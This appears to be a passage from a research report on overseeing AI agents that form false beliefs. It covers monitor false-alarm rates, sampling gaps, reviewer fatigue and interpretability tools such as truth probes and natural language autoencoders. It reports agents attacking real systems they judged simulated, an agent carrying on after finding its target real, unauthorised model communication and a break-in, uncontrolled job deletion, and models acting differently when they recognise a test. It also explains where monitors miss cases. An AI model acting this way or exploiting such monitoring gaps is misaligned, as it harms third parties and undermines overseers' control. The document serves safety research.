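A deluded agent can also pass its mistake on to a subagent when it delegates work. The subagent's monitor receives the first agent's instructions in place of the usual user request, so a plan based on a false belief can look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instructions before they reach the subagent.

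Similar training can also produce similar mistakes. Anthropic cut off the transcripts of the Mythos 5 and internal research model incidents just before key decisions and asked nine models whether the systems were real. Opus 4.8, the model behind the offline monitor, was among the least likely to say they were. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 gave that answer between about 0 and 22% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 gave it about 65% of the time on one transcript and 79% on the other. Developers could use this kind of test to choose a monitor.

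If a monitor fully shares the false belief, adding more copies of that monitor only repeats the mistake. A fixed rule can still work. For example, a program can block every connection to a system not on an approved list without any judgment about whether the internet is real. But someone has to write the list correctly, and an agent that needs broad internet access can't work under such a rule.

### The arithmetic of rare events

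Serious incidents are so rare that even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. To scan 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found only the four known incidents, which involved seven runs.

Suppose the reviewing model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts. (This rate is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published the real one.) According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that document for security specialists, about 50 transcripts a week reach human reviewers in the company's ordinary monitoring. At that pace, the false alarms alone would take years to read:

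| Transcripts reviewed | False alarms | Time to read them at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million | 481,000 | About 185 years |
| 9.2 million | 9,200 | About 3.5 years |

Even if the model caught all seven real runs among the 9.2 million, only about one alert in 1,300 would be genuine. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be below one in a million. Adding a second check that also wrongly flags 0.1% would leave about nine false alarms, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. Two copies of one model reading the same text will often make the same mistakes.

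Each extra filter can also discard real cases. Auto mode first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The second stage reduces the false-alarm rate on ordinary work from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of real oversteps missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The first stage of Anthropic's scan looked for signs of internet access rather than false beliefs, so it would have skipped an agent that misread a hospital calendar on a closed network. We therefore can't use the four incidents to estimate how common false beliefs are.

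Monitoring can also miss behaviour because it reads only a sample of some traffic. Anthropic's ordinary monitoring read all of some kinds of traffic and as little as 0.02% of others. The summary reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor picks actions at random at that rate, it will read about four of the 1,881 actions in a run like Mythos 5's. If it flags 1% of the actions it reads, as it did when the model's reasoning was included, the chance of at least one alert is about 4%. If it flags 50%, the chance is about 85%. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to nearly all of its internal use of agents.

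### From an alert to a response

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised communication by models in late May 2026, but nobody escalated it, according to a letter from US Representative Casar to Anthropic. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company took at least a week to realise that they were responsible.

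People are also poor at checking actions one by one. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. They stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Anthropic ran the study and sells the tool, and the testers were not protecting their own work, but the decline over a session suggests that fatigue contributed.

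GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that outsiders can't yet judge how well offline monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags artificial attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks then pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. The overall response rate could be much lower than the monitor's detection rate. If a company monitors half of its transcripts, and the monitor, the filter and the reviewer each pass on 80% of the real cases that reach them, only about 26% of real cases lead to a response. GovAI wants companies to publish the rate at each step and the delay before detection.

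IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor scanned tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. If the total was 20 million, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 transcripts, which is few enough for people to read. But a monitor can also raise few alerts because it misses cases. OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, which GovAI considers weak evidence because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

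Some agents are not monitored at all. One such agent deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters, and staff learned of it only from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nobody recorded what the agent was doing.

### Early signs

The closely studied cases suggest several signs that an overseer could look for before an agent does serious harm:

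| Sign | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation that fits any outcome | Mythos 5 took real security scanners for scripted actors | Ask what result would count against the belief |
| A belief the agent relies on but never tests | Claude 3.5 Haiku accused its supplier of theft without checking its stock again | Count how often the agent has checked the belief |
| Confidence that grows without new evidence | Mythos 5 became surer, turn by turn, that a software maintainer was simulated | Repeat the same orientation question |
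| Setting aside whether something is real | Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work either way | Search the reasoning for such remarks |
| A summary that treats a guess as a fact | A compaction summary called real things "sim" | Compare the summary with the evidence it replaces |
| A strange theory after a blocked task | The internal research model lost its target, then decided that the internet was a replica | Run a fresh-copy check after repeated failures |

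These signs come from runs that people studied because they went wrong. Nobody has reported how often the signs appear in sound runs, and some have innocent explanations. For example, a careful programmer might also say that a method works on both a test system and a real one.

Suppose a sign appears in 80% of deluded runs and 2% of sound ones, and one run in 10,000 is deluded. Among 10,000 runs, the sign would then appear in about 200 sound ones and probably in the deluded one. The sign alone would be far too weak a reason to shut an agent down, but checking only the runs that show it would reduce the number of fresh-copy checks from 10,000 to about 200.

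### Checks an agent can run itself

An agent could also test its own surroundings, as The Rusty Claw proposes with its Bitcoin check. Even a simulator that controls every web page, clock and tool output the agent sees can't directly change what the agent remembers about Bitcoin, including how the hash function works and roughly how hard it was to produce a block when the agent's training ended.

The agent first writes down that difficulty from memory. When it checks the block with its own code, it mixes in test cases whose answers it already knows, including some that should fail. If another model is making up the program's output, that model has to invent hash values and will probably get the test cases wrong. A very capable model that understood the agent's code could still get the test cases right and fake only the result for the block.

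A pass shows that the agent is connected to the real world, but not that everything it encounters is real. A test environment with internet access could pass and still contain invented patients. A failure shows even less, since a real hospital may block outside connections. The check also can't establish whether a particular person is an actor, which is what Mythos 5 got wrong in the UK AI Security Institute's test. And the agent has to post a public message, which it may not be allowed to do.

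Limits on an agent are safer when they don't depend on whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the claim is false, and the agent may explain the contradiction by deciding that the internet is fake. The instruction would still apply even if the agent believed this.

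### Permission to stop

An agent that can neither finish its task nor quit has a strong incentive to believe that some forbidden way of finishing it is allowed. Giving the agent permission to stop can remove this incentive, but in the replays of the internal research model, this worked less reliably once the model was already debating whether the internet was real.

The exit also has to work, unlike the quit command in the Opus 4.6 incident. Partners should now confirm before each test that the task is solvable, and monitor the run so that it ends if the model leaves the permitted scope. In ordinary use of Claude Code, auto mode returns control to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

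Agents might use an easy exit to avoid difficult work, since Mythos 5 sometimes invented reasons for giving up during training. The exit in the replays required a valid justification, and an overseer could ask a fresh copy to check that justification against the evidence. If the hospital agent could stop and report that the calendar disagreed with its sense of the date, it would not have to decide alone who was lying.

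## Detecting false beliefs from a model's internal activity

Because an agent's own account can mislead a monitor, researchers also search the model's activations for things it represents but does not write.

### How a truth probe works

The simplest tool is the probe, the kind of classifier that appeared in the experiments on planted beliefs. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical recipe. They start with statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through a model. At a chosen layer, one of the network's successive stages of processing, they record the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has read the whole statement. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers per statement. They subtract the average list μ and fit a set of weights w so that

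P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

is high for true statements and low for false ones. If w·(h − μ) is 2, the probe gives an 88% chance that the statement is true, and if it is −2, a 12% chance. The weights w are known as a truth direction.

A similar method works for a model's view of its situation. Researchers record activations on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test, then subtract one set from the other to get a direction for "I am being tested".

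The first truth probes date from 2022 and 2023. Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) recounts that this direction could reveal whether a statement was true even when the model gave the wrong answer. Others trained probes on labelled statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that one of these probes failed when the statements contained "not". Marks and Tegmark then reported truth directions that worked across different topics, which raised hopes of a general lie detector.

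Those hopes now look too high. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about cities and tested it on their negations. In some early layers, it classified almost all the original statements correctly but almost all the negations incorrectly, so it had probably learned something about the wording. This problem disappeared in the middle layers, but truth directions became unreliable when the model had to work out an answer in several steps, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. An agent's belief that the internet is simulated is a conclusion from many clues, so it is probably more like the multi-step cases than the simple statements about cities.

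### What a gap can reveal

A probe is most useful when its reading disagrees with what the model writes. Suppose three agents all write that the internet is simulated:

| Agent | What it writes | What its activations represent | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Sincerely deluded | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Correct | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |

A lying agent's words don't match its activations, and a rationalising agent's may not either. A deluded agent believes what it says, so even a perfect probe would give the same reading for it as for an agent whose belief is correct. Only checking the belief against the world can distinguish the two. This happened in the experiments on planted beliefs, where probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as true.

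A gap doesn't prove dishonesty either. A model arguing against a possibility has to represent it, and an undecided model may represent both answers.

Activations can still help with sincere delusions by showing an overseer which belief to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found signs that the model had formed the belief early on that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers traced the habit to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The activations pointed to the belief, but the researchers needed the conversation and the training data to see that it was unfounded.

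### Turning activations into text

The tool they used, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one set of activations and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

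Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result from 0, for always guessing the average activations, to 1, for a perfect copy. They first trained both parts on summaries of the text the model had been reading, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and in some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the score improved.

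NLAs also confabulate, or make up details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more reliable than those that appear once. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text the model was reading, because there is no reference against which to check claims about the model's thinking.

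The template lens is simpler. It measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes just before a given word in a large body of text. If the activation resembles those that usually precede "perhaps", the model may be representing doubt. The researcher must choose the words in advance, and the lens can miss much of what the model is representing. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tested it on puzzles in which a model must think of an unstated phrase, such as "black hole", on the way to an answer. Across five open models, the lens ranked the phrase among its top ten readings only 21.7% of the time. A single word such as "perhaps" should be easier to detect.

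Using their own method, which did better, they found an example of a model noticing a problem and not mentioning it. They gave the model two versions of a puzzle about ages, one of them contradictory. The model named the same person as the youngest in both, but in the contradictory version its activations represented "contradiction between the statements". An agent could ignore evidence against a false belief in the same way.

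### What the tools found in Mythos 5

Anthropic applied both tools to the run in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems. At 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a sign that it was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page and entered a test card number, the NLA described a real payment page.

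In sentences where the model stated without hedging that the environment was simulated, the template lens showed raised signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

Anthropic also ran NLAs on answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%), most of the repeat readings described the model as rationalising, for instance as "building a justification for continuing".

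Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't match its internal state, partly because NLAs confabulate and the template lens only scores single words. The rationalisation signals also have an innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued its task, so "building a justification" may just describe the text. Anthropic has more confidence in the models' written reasoning and answers to questions because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

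The 44 actions would be stronger evidence of hidden doubts if Anthropic had reported a control for them, as it did for the template lens. If NLAs also produced "this is real" signals in 19% of cases when Mythos 5 really was in a simulation, the signals would not be evidence of hidden doubts. A description of a "real" payment page might also refer only to how the page looked. No such signal appeared at the other 190 actions, which is compatible with a sincere belief, though an NLA could also have missed a doubt.

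Anthropic did report a comparison for the internal research model, which often said it would stop if its target were real, then carried on. Ten of 210 such answers showed a stable rationalisation signal, while Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This doesn't rule out the innocent reading, because only the first group contained a justification to describe. In the original run, the signal appeared consistently at only one point, when the model looked for reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real. Elsewhere in the run, its reasoning showed no sign of a hidden belief that the internet was real, which fits a sincere mistake better than a lie.

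### When an accurate belief does not guide the action

An agent can also act badly while representing its situation correctly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a small grid game where the agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They recorded 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, which could see the whole grid at every step. They used probes to estimate what the model represented about its position, the key and the door, then inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each situation.

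The belief–action gap is the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that its target is real. Stopping is worth 1 if the target is real and 0 if it is simulated, and continuing is worth the reverse. Given this belief, stopping has an expected value of 0.8 and continuing has 0.2, so if the agent continues, the gap is 0.6. Knowing the truth would add another 0.2, because the agent could then always choose the action worth 1.

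When the researchers forced gpt-oss-20b to act before reasoning, its average gap was 0.467, compared with 0.268 after reasoning. The probes identified its exact position in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, so reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions into line with its decoded beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. However, part of the drop in the gap could come from the measurement, because the researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, and vaguer beliefs make the available actions look more alike.

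The researchers also asked the model about its surroundings at points during its reasoning, without using the probes. Its preferred action changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases, it switched from a good action to a bad one, and in 66 of them all six of its answers about the current state were still correct. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but still walked into it.

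The reasoning text strongly affected the model's action. When the researchers added one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if its confidence in its eventual action was below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time even when its confidence was 95% or above. Shifting the activations towards a chosen action worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random shift. The edits may have been in the wrong place, but the result shows that researchers who can read something from a model's activations can't necessarily use it to control the model.

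Okcu and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, in a simple game that gave it no reason to deceive itself. Still, their result resembles the replays in which added evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to say that its target might be real, but not less likely to attack. A detector of false beliefs would miss an agent whose beliefs are accurate but don't affect what it does.

### Tracking drift from a model's usual character

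Some researchers track a model's character instead of particular beliefs. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as a tendency to make things up. Researchers find each vector by comparing the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The assistant axis, which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, measures how far a model has moved from its usual role as an assistant. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia presents the axis as a way to monitor and stabilise a model's character.

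A tool like this might have raised an alarm when the shop agent Claudius began claiming to have a body. It would be less likely to catch Mythos 5, which may have been acting as a diligent assistant throughout, or a model that is wrong about the year but otherwise behaves normally. It would also flag harmless role-play.

The Jacobian lens might help identify role-play. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the word "fictional" appears in the lens when Claude plays another character. But the same word could appear when an agent sincerely believes real people are fictional, so an overseer would still need to check how the agent acts.

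### Whether models can report their own states

To test whether a model can introspect, researchers can add the activation pattern for a concept to its network and ask whether it notices anything unusual. They know what they added, so they can check the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which models could sometimes name the added concept.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest why such reports are possible but limited. They found a small set of representations that models can put into words, hold in mind when asked to, and use in reasoning. Most of a model's internal processing lies outside this set. A model could therefore report correctly that it thinks the internet is simulated, but have no access to whatever made it favor that conclusion, such as pressure to finish a task.

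The reportable representations affect behaviour. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and removing the matching representations sometimes caused the model to behave harmfully when it had not done so before. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

Introspection is more useful for detecting lies than for detecting delusions, because a deluded agent with perfect access to its own states would accurately report a false belief.

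### Testing a detector without known beliefs

Researchers would normally measure a detector's accuracy by comparing its readings with the right answers, but nobody can observe a model's true beliefs. Taking the labels from the model's written reasoning doesn't solve this because, as Smith and colleagues point out about deception, it would label every case the reasoning doesn't mention as harmless, and those are the cases the detector is supposed to find.

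Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made changes that should raise or lower a model's belief that it was being tested, and checked whether the NLA readings followed. They did so in three ways:

- The readings suggested suspicion in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion.
- Shifting the activations towards "this is a test" raised the readings in all six tests they tried, and shifting them the other way lowered them.
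- Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests lowered the readings or left them unchanged in all eleven tests.

In similar experiments, a simple Jacobian lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" moved in the same directions. But the two tools don't always agree. In the Russian case, the NLA picked up "Russian" before the first obvious clue, the word "vodka", and the lens did not. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the Jacobian lens as limited but useful for tasks such as generating hypotheses about odd behaviour.

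These experiments show only that the readings move in the right direction. A reading of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested. In one experiment, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long response. A detector that responds only to test-like wording could also pass the third check, because making a prompt more realistic changes its wording.

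The evidence is stronger when changing the detected representation changes the model's choices. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

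A test for delusion would need runs in which a model sees the same evidence but reaches different conclusions. Replays can provide these, since the internal research model did not always decide that it was in a simulation. Researchers could record the model's internal activity at points where it writes nothing about whether it is in a simulation, then try to predict which replays will include actions that make sense only in a simulation, such as entering a test card number. If these recordings predict the actions better than the model's own statements do, they probably capture a belief that guides what it does. To tell whether that belief is false, researchers would still have to check whether the internet was real.
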